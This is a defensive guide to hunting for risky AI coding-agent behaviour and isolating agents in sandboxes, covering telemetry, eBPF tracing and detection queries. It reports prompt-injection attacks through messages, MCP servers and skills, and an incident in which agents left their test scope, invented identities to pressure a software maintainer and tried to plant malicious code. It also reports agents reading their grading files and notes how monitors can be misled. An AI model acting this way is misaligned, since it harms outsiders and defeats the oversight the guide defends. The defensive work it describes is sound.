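# Hunting for risky AI agent behaviour and isolating AI tools in restricted environments

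## How AI agents act on a computer and how they cause harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or reading a file, and other software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way on developers' laptops and on the servers that build and test software. An agent usually has the same access rights as the person or service that started it, so if a developer can read a password file or delete a database, the agent they launch usually can too.

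Security teams handle this risk through threat hunting and isolation. Threat hunting means searching the records of computers, networks and accounts for agent behaviour that could do damage. Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact, whatever the program tries to do. Both require a clear understanding of what an agent normally does on a machine.

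### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, in a repeating cycle:

1. The software sends the user's request to the model, usually over the internet to the company that runs the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a request for one action, such as running a command.
3. The software starts a short-lived shell (the program that runs typed commands), which executes the command and exits.
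4. The software collects the output and sends it back to the model.
5. The model requests another tool call, or writes a final answer and the cycle ends.

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded this cycle for the security company Sysdig. They monitored the system calls of three coding agents. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. One session went through five cycles in 10 seconds. In each cycle the agent started a new shell for a single command, then contacted the model's service again. The developer saw one response, while the kernel registered 64 program starts and several outgoing encrypted connections. The process tree, which shows which program started which, was several levels deep, with the agent at the top, the shells below it and the commands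 below the shells. Hernández and Lo Prete do not name the agent or the task, so the figures indicate scale but cannot serve as a baseline.

Kernel events like these are one form of telemetry, the records that computers, networks and services keep of their activity. On company machines, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software often collects these events. EDR records process, file and network events and can block some of them.

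The way defenders normally use such records works poorly for agents. A conventional program's code limits what it does, so a security team can learn its normal behaviour and raise an alert when it deviates. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every task. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore compare agents more to people at a keyboard than to conventional programs. Starting dozens of shells, reading hundreds of files and contacting an outside service every few seconds can all be normal for an agent.

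### Text that misleads the agent

An agent can cause harm through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. This works because the user's request and outside material both reach the model as natural language through the same channel, and current models cannot reliably keep the two apart. The text may be in a code comment, an error message or a software package's documentation. It may also come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. The attacker does not need access to the victim's machine.

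Hernández and Lo Prete cite two cases that ended in stolen credentials. The security firm PromptArmor documented an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the Slack messaging service, in which the attacker's instructions were in ordinary messages. Backslash Security documented an attack in which a malicious MCP server led the Cursor code editor to run a command that sent credentials out.

Injections are difficult for defenders to investigate because the user, the account and the software are all genuine. The injection happens inside the model's processing, which the kernel can't monitor. Telemetry can show the results, such as a file read, an unexpected program or a connection to a strange address. To find the cause, the investigator also needs a copy of what the agent read before its behaviour changed. After finding the injected text, the investigator has to identify every other agent that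 read it, because the same page or package can mislead many of them.

### An agent that exceeds its scope

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Its scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its task permits. Going outside this scope may be the quickest way to finish the task, or appear to be the only way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, met this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to selected cybersecurity partners, accounted for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case a Mythos 5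 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project that had no connection with the test, and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. (OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cyber evaluation that month.)

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had, however, set up the exercise in ways that made such behaviour possible:

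- The agents had open internet access, so that they could download tools.
- AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
- In a number of runs a faulty prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the intended scope. Some agents crossed the line even with correct instructions.
- No instruction told the agents to leave outside parties alone.

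The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI reports that none tried. The virtual machines kept them away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the lack of network restrictions and classifiers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

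Agents went out of scope in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that rate comes from a difficult hacking exercise with the filters off and cannot be applied to an agent that fixes bugs in an office. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The figures also cannot be used to rank the models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not shown that the two models faced matching conditions. The runs do show that an agent can leave its scope, and keep going for more than a day, without an attacker to mislead it. One of the conditions that made this possible is also common in ordinary use, since many coding agents can reach any internet address that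 their user can.

A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests the case was not a one-off. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%; the other four models did so in 1% or fewer. The classifiers were off here too, and the study covers only cybersecurity challenges. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might behave differently on a real network. The latest Anthropic models may have low rates partly because they are better at recognising when their conduct is being tested.

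The same researchers replayed the July incident with simulated tool responses and edited the summary of earlier work that the agent used to resume its task. Even when the edited summary stated that the maintainer was a real outsider and forbade the attack in a separate section, Mythos 5 went ahead in three of 25 trials. Operators would not normally put a rule in such a summary, as the researchers point out, and a prohibition in the main prompt might work better, but three in 25 is still too many for a written instruction to count as a barrier.

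In a case like this, the defender has no planted text to find and no hostile server to block. Each step may look legitimate, since developers open accounts and propose code changes every day. The defender can expose the problem only by comparing the agent's actions with its task, which requires a written record of what the task permitted. Asking the agent is a poor substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they stated, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

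### A tool that someone has tampered with

An attacker may alter the software around the model, whether that is the agent program, an extension to it (as happened with a Claude Code extension) or an MCP server that it uses. A single injected message may mislead an agent once, but Hernández and Lo Prete warn that a compromised MCP server becomes a continuous channel for injected instructions or stolen data.

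Here the defender mainly needs to find out which copy of the software runs on which machines. The evidence is in installation records, version numbers, digital signatures and lists of connected MCP servers. Every machine with the altered copy is suspect, whatever its user asked the agent to do. The agent's logs are also suspect, because the altered program may have written them. The investigator should check them against records from the operating system or the network. Ending the session does not help if the next one loads the same files. The team has to remove the altered component and replace every credential it could have read.

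### A person who directs the agent to do harm

An employee with legitimate access, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account, can tell an agent to copy customer data or search for weaknesses in the company's network. The agent then works as designed, and its permission prompts offer little protection because the person answering them wants the action to go ahead. That person may also be able to turn the prompts off. The three agents that Hernández and Lo Prete studied all accept launch options that disable their built-in safety controls. The makers intended these options for automated work in trusted environments.

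The investigator therefore checks identity and intent, using sign-in records to see whose account started the session and from where, and the prompt history to see what that person asked for. Because the response starts with the account and may become a personnel or criminal matter, the investigator should rule out the other causes first. An innocent user's agent that followed an injected instruction can leave the same process tree as a thief's agent.

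### The hunt cycle

Different causes often produce the same events. Injected text, a tampered MCP server and a dishonest employee can each lead to an agent process reading a file it should not. Hernández and Lo Prete build their detection rules around such behaviour rather than the method of attack, so that one rule covers several causes.

A threat hunt applies the same idea to records that already exist. It is a search of telemetry that starts from a hypothesis about harmful behaviour, not from an alert, and so it can find things for which nobody has yet written a rule. The work runs in five steps:

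1. State a hypothesis that the records could prove wrong. For example: in the past month, coding agents on developers' laptops have read cloud credentials that their tasks did not need.
2. List the records that the question requires and check that they exist. This example needs file-read events, process trees and the agents' session logs. If the laptops do not record file reads, an empty result means nothing.
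3. Run the query. Here it selects every read of a credential file by a process whose chain of parents leads back to an agent.
4. Review the results against the tasks. An agent that a developer asked to deploy a service has good reason to read cloud credentials, while one that corrects spelling in a manual does not.
5. Turn whatever separated the harmful cases from the ordinary ones into a lasting detection rule, with exceptions for known legitimate work. If the hunt found nothing, write down which machines and dates it covered.

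AISI's response in July was similar, although an alert prompted it. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff traced the traffic to one agent and, within an hour of the alert, had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the full set of runs for similar incidents, using automated scans and expert reading, which raised the total from one run to 10. AISI has since begun to audit older evaluations and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

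### Why hunting and isolation need each other

Hunting on its own comes too late. The unsanctioned activity at AISI began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the Sysdig session shows how much an agent can do in the time it takes a person to open a log. A sandbox limits what an agent can do before any damage occurs. It also works without the agent's cooperation, which the follow-up study suggests is important. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in their recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as a blocked email port, and not the harm or the limits of the task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

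Limits on an agent have to be enforced from outside it. Permission prompts and other built-in controls run with the same rights as the agent, so a manipulated agent may be able to switch them off.

Isolation alone also leaves a gap, because an agent needs some outside access to do useful work, and harm can pass through that access. At AISI, it passed through the internet connection while the virtual machines held. Somebody therefore has to watch the permitted routes, which is easier in a tight sandbox because the range of normal behaviour is narrower. A connection to an unfamiliar website is one of thousands on an open laptop, but a sandbox that permits only three destinations logs a refusal when an agent tries to reach a fourth, and an analyst can investigate it the same day. Hunts also show which permissions no task uses, so the team can withdraw them.

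Opinions differ on how much automated monitoring would catch. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues write that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack appear legitimate. The monitors in the two cases may differ, but a monitor that gives weight to an agent's stated reasons can be misled by the agent's mistakes, so there is good reason to base hunts on file, process and network records.

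## Finding the agents and collecting records of what they do

A security team can hunt only on machines where it knows agents run and has records of their actions. Many companies do not know which agents their staff use. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments. Just over half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed, and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

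### Building the inventory

The team starts the inventory by detecting installations. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote a detection rule that fires when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the installation of a known agent. The team can treat each match as an unauthorised installation on servers where nobody should run an agent, and as a new entry in the inventory on developers' machines.

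The rule cannot find an agent that was installed before monitoring began, so the team also searches disks for the agents' program files and configuration directories. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI keep their settings, session data and access tokens in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` and `~/.codex/` in the user's home folder. These directories remain when the agent is not running. Some agents have no program of their own. GitHub Copilot's agent mode works inside a code editor, so the team also needs a list of each editor's extensions and AI features. An employee's home-made agent may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer.

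MCP servers should be listed separately. Agents usually read the names of their servers from a configuration file, such as `~/.claude.json` for Claude Code, `~/.codex/config.toml` for Codex or `~/.cursor/mcp.json` for the Cursor editor. A software project's folder may contain another, such as `.mcp.json`. Canale and Soulis evaluated a version of the detector that read only the files in the user's profile, so it missed servers listed in project files.

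Usage records show which of the servers in an agent's configuration files it actually uses. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which makes search and security software, began logging what Cursor did on its employees' machines. The company found more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which were each used by only one or two people. Until then, it had listed only the servers that people remembered to mention.

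The last part of the inventory is traffic to model providers. A connection to OpenAI's or Anthropic's service is a good clue that an agent is present. Other routes are harder to recognise:

- Cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure resell models under the customer's own web address.
- Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests on to many providers, so the traffic shows only the aggregator.
- A relay can offer a provider's service under any domain name.
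- A model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

Users can often switch between these routes by changing one environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. Canale and Soulis collect these variables as evidence because an unusual model address in one can reveal a relay.

### Why one rule cannot identify every agent

A list of running processes does not label agents as such. Hernández and Lo Prete found that the three agents they monitored look quite different to the operating system:

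- Claude Code is a single program built with Bun, which runs JavaScript code. Its path depends on the installation.
- Gemini CLI is a script that runs on Node.js, another JavaScript runtime. The process list shows the machine's shared Node program, which many unrelated applications also use.
- Codex CLI is a compiled program, written in the Rust language, with a path of its own.

A rule that matches on Node would flag every Node application on the machine but miss both Claude Code and Codex. Hernández and Lo Prete so identify each agent separately, by its installation path and its chain of parent processes. A security team has to check these identifiers whenever a maker changes how it packages its agent.

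Searching for behaviour that all agents share, such as a process that holds a connection to a remote service and starts shells, would be simpler, but it would also flag JavaScript package installations and administrators' automation scripts. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. The processes and connections have the same structure in both cases, so only the identity of the software or of the remote service can distinguish them.

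Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads, running each five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own tool, Agent Detector, which also checks for known AI software and model services, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. They consider the test too small to rank detectors.

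Agent Detector's main weakness is that it scans once an hour, while the records it uses to identify services expire within one to five minutes. Many providers share a content-delivery network with unrelated websites, so a connection's IP address does not identify the service. The tool instead looks up the name in the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of the internet names the computer has recently contacted. About one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The tool also missed very short-lived agents, undeclared relays and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. A permanent DNS log would help with the expired entries but not with undeclared relays.

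### Where the records come from

Once the team knows where the agents are, it needs records of their actions. Every source of these records has gaps, and the agent or its user can access some of the sources.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Can the agent or its user alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR events | Program starts, parent processes, file changes and connections, by user and host | The prompt and the reason for an action; on many machines, file reads | Normally not with ordinary user rights; an administrator may be able to disable the software |
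| OpenTelemetry export from the agent | Prompts, tool calls, approvals and requests to the model | What a script does after the agent starts it; much of the content under default settings | Yes, unless administrators lock the settings; a tampered agent can also send false records |
| Editor hooks | Tool calls, commands, file paths and MCP servers | What happens inside a command; in Elastic's set-up, prompts and replies | Yes, with administrator rights; a user may also be able to edit the local log before upload |
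| Provider audit interface | Session transcripts from the company's accounts | Personal accounts, other providers' agents and effects on the machine | Not by editing files on the laptop |
| eBPF tracing | Program starts, file access and connections below the level of a tool call | The purpose of an action, unless the tool also captures model traffic | Not without control of the kernel or the monitoring software |
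| Network logs | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Usually the process responsible and the encrypted content; local models | Not from the laptop, though a user can leave the company network |
| Identity logs | Sign-ins and the use of accounts and access tokens | Whether a person or an agent used the account | Normally not without administrator rights over the identity system |

Companies usually start with endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools because most already have them, but they have to get the prompts and the model's reasoning from the agent or its provider.

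### The agent's own logs

Several agents can send records through OpenTelemetry, a common format for reporting software activity. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual for Claude Code's export, lists separate events for the user's prompt, each request to the model, each permission decision and each tool result. The permission event records whether a stored rule, an automatic check or the user made the decision. Other events list the plugins at the start of a session and the MCP servers that connect, which helps keep the inventory current. Codex CLI has a similar export. According to *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), its opening event includes the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected MCP servers, so an investigator can check which protections were on when the session began.

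The default settings leave out much of what a hunter needs. Claude Code exports nothing until somebody enables telemetry, and Codex's export is also off by default, according to *OpenTelemetry events*, vishnu-oai's note to the code change that introduced it. Both hide prompt text unless the operator chooses otherwise. Claude Code also omits tool details, so the team can learn that a shell command ran for two seconds and succeeded, but not which command it was. A tool from an MCP server that the user added appears only as `mcp_tool`. The setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the commands and the server names. To look for injected text, the team can also turn on export of complete requests and replies, which contain the conversation history.

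Administrators can lock the address where Claude Code sends its records, and the program then removes any conflicting addresses a developer has set. The developer can still turn the export off unless administrators lock that setting too. Versions before 2.1.217 let a user's own settings redirect some records, so the inventory should include version numbers.

Another way to collect records is through hooks, which are outside programs that the agent runs at set points, such as before a shell command. Cursor sends the hook a description of the action and, for some actions, waits for permission to continue. Elastic's script always returns "allow" and then logs the user, host, session, command and file path. Elastic chose to record actions rather than block them because it expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. In two months it collected over 13 million events from more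 than 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which makes these logs valuable where EDR does not record reads.

The rollout showed that logging can fail unnoticed. Cursor loads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment system reported success even though editors that had not restarted sent no records. A script whose path contained a space never ran. After deployment, the team should run a short session with each agent and check that the events reach the central store. Elastic also recommends comparing the hook logs with a separate inventory from a tool such as osquery, which reports the software and files on a machine. A computer that has Cursor but sends no events needs attention, because a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. An employee who signs in to Cursor with a personal account can also avoid the hooks that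 Elastic distributes through its company account.

A team can also collect the session files that agents keep on disk. The sensor described in *ADR* (2026) reads the local files of the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline once an hour, taking 0.182 seconds per run on average. These files contain the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. However, the user's other programs can normally access them too, and the sensor misses anything that disappears between runs. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers retrieve transcripts of sessions with Cowork, the general-purpose agent in its desktop application, through a Compliance API, an interface for audits.

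Even a complete agent log records nothing smaller than a single action, as Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy*. If the agent runs a script that reads ten files and contacts two servers, the log contains only the command that ran the script.

### Tracing system calls with eBPF

On Linux, a team can use eBPF to record what happens inside such a script. eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, so the records do not depend on the agent's own account of its work. Researchers have used eBPF to build several systems that record what agents do, though their published tests ran on Linux. On Windows and macOS laptops, EDR remains the more practical source of records.

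*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines records of an agent's actions and its conversation with the model. The system copies the conversation in readable form as it passes through an encryption library. It also records the programs that the agent and its descendant processes start, the files they access and the connections they make. To decide which reply led to which action, it uses process ancestry, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and shared text such as a file name. A second language model then checks the combined record for actions that do not fit the task.

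Zheng and colleagues tested whether AgentSight could detect prompt injection in one case. A coding agent had to build a software project whose documentation led it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and its second model correctly identified an attack. One case is not enough to estimate how often the system detects attacks or raises false alarms. Bühler and colleagues warn that injected text can also mislead a model that acts as a judge, as AgentSight's second model does. In three ordinary Claude Code tasks, each run three times with and without the system, AgentSight increased the running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%.

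*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a newer design that assigns identifiers, inside the kernel, to exchanges with the model and passes those identifiers on to related processes, files and network connections. The design therefore relies less on timing to guess which events are related.

Process ancestry fails when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow the file instead. Every process and file has a mark, which is 1 if it has a link to the agent and 0 if it does not. When an event connects a source to a destination, the kernel updates the destination's mark:

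new mark = old mark OR source's mark

A child process therefore inherits its parent's mark, a file takes the mark of a process that writes to it, and a process takes the mark of a file that it reads. When a child process ends, its parent takes its mark. This last rule helps track activity that passes through short-lived processes, but it can create false links if the parent never used the child's output.

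In the researchers' test scenario, a script started by the agent wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program later read. The team ran the scenario 30 times on each of two computers with each of Agent-Warden's two methods of storing the marks, and all 120 runs produced the complete chain. Langfuse, which traces agents at the application level, did not follow the chain past the file. The test shows that the method is repeatable, but it does not measure detection of unknown attacks because the team designed the scenario to produce this chain. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%. It does not follow network connections or prompts, and it misses some faster ways of accessing files. Its marks on files do not survive a restart.

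Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to examine an agent before a company relies on it. The agent works in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, while AgentSpy records it from outside the agent program. Fixed rules look for four kinds of action:

- reading passwords and private keys;
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's work folder;
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges;
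- contacting hosts that are not on the allowlist.

For the security checks, AgentSpy uses Falco, the open-source monitor on which Hernández and Lo Prete also based their rules, with an eBPF driver.

The team tested these rules with malicious skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. Each of five kinds of attack had one test case, which was run five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs in which no attack took place. All four missed attacks were in the backdoor case, in which a script added an attacker's address to the project's settings for Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code. The change stayed inside the permitted work folder and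 would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. A custom rule could flag such changes, but they are legitimate in some tasks.

In a separate experiment with no planted attacks, Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. Two reviewers who read AgentSpy's summaries found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the combinations. In six of these, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

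The researchers found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, each based on ten runs with monitoring and ten without. Running times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up, so a team should measure it on its own machines.

### Joining the records

No single identifier runs through all these sources. An analyst has to connect them in stages:

1. Start in the agent's log. Claude Code attaches a `prompt.id` to everything that follows one user request and a `tool_use_id` to each tool call.
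2. Find the process that carried out the tool call. Match the host, user, command and time, and check that the process descends from the agent.
3. Follow the child processes. Use each process's start time together with its number, because the operating system reuses the numbers.
4. Match the connections of these processes to firewall or proxy logs by address, port and time.
5. Search the identity logs for the accounts and credentials that the processes used, starting from the same time.

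Matching the agent's log to operating system records is the least certain step. Claude Code's standard event fields include the user's email address where available, but not the host name, which a team can add as a custom label on each machine. Claude Code also passes the `tool_use_id` to its hooks, so a hook script could record it with the process IDs, which would make matching much more reliable than using time alone.

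In Claude Code, the `/clear` command starts a new session identifier within the same process, so a search for one identifier may miss earlier work. A resumed session keeps its identifier, but its event numbers come from the new process and can repeat. Anthropic advises sorting events by timestamp and using event numbers only to break ties. For events from different sources, this works only if the machines' clocks agree.

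The following chain adapts an example from Bühler and colleagues. A user asks an agent to check a bibliography for invented citations, but someone has inserted an instruction to run a harmful script into the agent's skill. The times, identifiers and firewall entry are illustrative.

| Time | Source | Event | Link to the rest of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent log | The user asks for a check of the bibliography | Prompt P1, session S1, user and host |
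| 09:14:20 | Agent log | The agent approves a tool call to run a script from the skill | Prompt P1, tool call T7 |
| 09:14:20 | Process event | A shell starts the script | Same host, user, command and time as T7; the agent is an ancestor |
| 09:14:21 | File event | A file-transfer program opens a private key | The script is its parent process |
| 09:14:21 | Connection event | The same program contacts an unfamiliar server | Same process number and start time |
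| 09:14:21 | Firewall log | The laptop sends data to that server | Same address, port and time |
| 09:14:22 | Process event | The script runs the citation check that the user expects | Same process as the script |
| 09:14:25 | Agent log | The tool call ends without an error | Tool call T7 |

The agent log looks harmless on its own because it contains a plausible script that finished normally. The endpoint events show a private key leaving the machine, but not what the user had asked for. By combining the two, an investigator can see that the agent had no reason to open the key for this task, and can trace the instruction to the skill that contained it. The investigator would next search for other machines with the same skill and for any sign-in with the stolen key.

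### Retention and privacy

Records detailed enough for this work are also sensitive. Prompts and tool output can include source code, customer data and passwords, and a command may contain an access token. Complete requests exported from Claude Code include the conversation history, so a secret the agent read once may appear in many later entries. Tools such as AgentSight, which capture decrypted model traffic, collect the same kind of material.

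Elastic avoids part of this problem by leaving out file contents, prompts and model replies. It still treats the logs as a detailed record of how individual engineers work. General security staff cannot see the agent fields, and only the small team that runs the system has full access. Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page describing what it collects, who can search it and why. The company reports no objections to the principle. Each log entry also holds the original data from the hook, so a team that copies the script should check what its own version of Cursor includes in that data.

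To investigate a prompt injection, analysts still need the text that the agent read, so one option is to keep two stores. One holds commands, file paths and identifiers, which the wider security team can search. The other is restricted and holds prompts and tool output. Analysts open it only for a named investigation, with a record of each access. The team can delete the restricted records sooner, as long as it keeps them long enough to notice an incident and preserve what it needs.

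Copies on the laptop also need limits on access and retention. Elastic's script makes its log files readable only by their owner and deletes them after 30 days, since the central store keeps the lasting copy. The agents' own session files may stay on the machine longer, where any program running under the user's account can read them. Before deleting these files sooner, a team should check that the central records are complete, because investigators may need the session files after an incident.

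## Signs to look for on the endpoint

Once a team can trace a process back to an agent, it can search its endpoints (the laptops, workstations and servers where agents run) for actions that put the company at risk. Few are strong evidence on their own, because ordinary agents now do many things that used to suggest an intruder.

### How ordinary agents set off alarms

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines this overlap on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. It covers cases in which a rule blocked an agent or a program the agent had started. Counted by distinct machines, 56.2% of these blocking hits concerned credential access (attempts to obtain passwords, keys or access tokens) and 28.8% concerned execution (suspicious ways of running commands and programs). Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without blocking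 it. Of the hits on silent rules, 38.5% concerned evasion of security software and 34.0% concerned command and control, the traffic through which an attacker directs a compromised machine.

Some of the rules are older than coding agents. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote one to catch attackers who lightly disguise their commands in PowerShell, a Windows command shell, by formatting text in a particular way. Agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule.

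The percentages are shares of alarms, so they do not show how often harm occurs. Sophos does not state how many machines it monitored, how many of them ran agents or how many hits came from real attacks. The 56.2% would be the same whether one machine in ten had an alarm or one in ten thousand. Sophos calls the data a first pass. The study does provide examples of innocent or unexplained agent behaviour, which a hunter needs to interpret the results of the searches below.

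### Approval prompts or sandboxing switched off at launch

A team can start with the hypothesis that agents are running without their built-in protections on machines where nobody has approved this. It can test this by searching process-start events, which normally include the full command line. For Claude Code, a search for `dangerously-skip-permissions` finds the option that turns off approval prompts, along with a close variant that begins with `--allow`. Other agents have their own options, so the team needs a list of these options for each agent in its inventory. A command-line search also misses protections that a settings file has turned off, but for Codex CLI, the opening telemetry event shows them.

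Most matches will come from developers who find the prompts slow, or from automated jobs with nobody to answer them. However, Hernández and Lo Prete point out that anyone who can influence how the agent starts can add the option. An attacker might change a shell alias (a shortcut for a longer command), a build server's configuration or an environment variable. The investigator should therefore check which program started the agent and ask the user whether they chose the option.

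The match is urgent if the user did not choose it, or if the machine holds credentials for live systems. It is also one of the few signs that can appear before any damage, since the agent has not yet run a command.

### Reads of credential stores and keys

Here the team looks for an agent that has obtained a credential its task did not require. The best evidence is a file-read event. Where the endpoint software does not record reads, process-start events can show programs that list or print stored credentials, such as `cmdkey` on Windows and `security` on macOS. In pseudocode, the search is:

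```
FIND file reads and credential-tool starts in the past 30 days
WHERE the process is a known agent or descends from one
  AND the target is a browser password store, an SSH private key,
      a cloud credential file or the system's password store
  AND NOT (the target is the agent's own login token
           AND the command is the one the agent normally uses)
GROUP BY host, user, agent session, target
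```

The exception is necessary because Claude Code on a Mac reads its own login token from the Keychain, the system's password store. Elastic found that this documented behaviour triggers a general rule for programs started by AI tools. The exception should cover only that Keychain entry. A broader one would hide a case Elastic found on another machine, in which a Cursor agent tried to export decrypted Keychain contents and filter them for access tokens to MCP servers and to Linear, a project-management service. Endpoint controls blocked the export.

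Browser automation is another common innocent cause. A single rule, which covers programs that decrypt a browser's stored secrets, produced 42.6% of the blocking credential hits in Sophos' data. In Sophos' example, Claude Code was using a browsing skill from GStack, a popular collection of agent skills, and the skill decrypted browser data to control a session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the block was right.

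In another Sophos case, Claude Code, running with approval prompts off, closed the user's browser processes, started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores, and queried Windows Credential Manager. Sophos does not know why, and writes that the Credential Manager query alone would justify a call from an analyst.

The number and variety of credentials an agent reads matter most when deciding which alerts are urgent. An agent that reads one cloud key before a deployment is probably doing its job, but one that collects browser passwords, SSH keys and cloud tokens within a minute has no obvious reason to. An outgoing connection soon afterwards makes the case more serious. In 27 confirmed cases of credential-stealing malware, attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection, according to an Elastic report summarised in Help Net Security's *Week in review*. Those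 cases involved ordinary malware, but a credential stolen through an agent can be used just as quickly, so the team should replace stolen credentials before it finishes investigating.

### Another program reading the agent's configuration

This hunt treats the agent as the target and tests the hypothesis that another program has read its access token or session history from directories such as `~/.claude/` or `~/.codex/`. The query selects every read or write in these directories by a process other than the agent or its descendants. On a Mac, it should also include any other program that requests Claude Code's token from the Keychain.

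Backup software, search indexers and virus scanners will match, as will the team's own tools, including any sensor that collects session files from the disk. These programs have stable names and signatures, so the team can exclude them individually after a few days. Any remaining match deserves quick attention, especially if the program is unsigned, arrived recently or also reads browser passwords.

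A stolen agent token gives access to a model account, and Hernández and Lo Prete note that it can also expose conversation history and billing systems. It may also help the attacker control other machines. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team documented SesameOp, malware that received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Its operators deleted the messages afterwards. With a victim's token, an attacker could use the same method without opening an account. In a laboratory test summarised by Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Darktrace controlled Claude Code remotely through a memory feature of Anthropic's platform and extracted a 1 GB file through its file service.

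### Changes to instructions, hooks or MCP settings

An attacker who can edit the files an agent loads at the start of a session can influence every later session. The team searches for writes to instruction files, memory files, hook settings and lists of MCP servers, and records which process made each change. The search should include files inside software projects, because a developer may download a project that contains a malicious file.

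ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* describes three flaws that made such files especially dangerous. One allowed a project's settings file to bypass the user's consent, and another allowed an MCP configuration to run shell commands automatically. Because of the third, a project that set the model's address to an attacker's server could make Claude Code send the user's API key there before it displayed a warning about the project. Anthropic fixed the reported flaws in version 2.0.65, so the version numbers in the inventory show which machines remain exposed.

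Developers often change these files, and so do agents. In its macOS case, Elastic saw the ordinary file utility `cat` write to Claude Code's project memory. The agent may have run `cat` in a shell command to update its own notes, although the write looked like interference by another program. Process ancestry can usually show whether the agent launched the command.

How urgent a change is depends on what changed. A new hook that runs a command, an unknown MCP server or a different model address needs immediate attention, particularly if no person or management tool made the change. Changes such as a new code formatting preference can wait.

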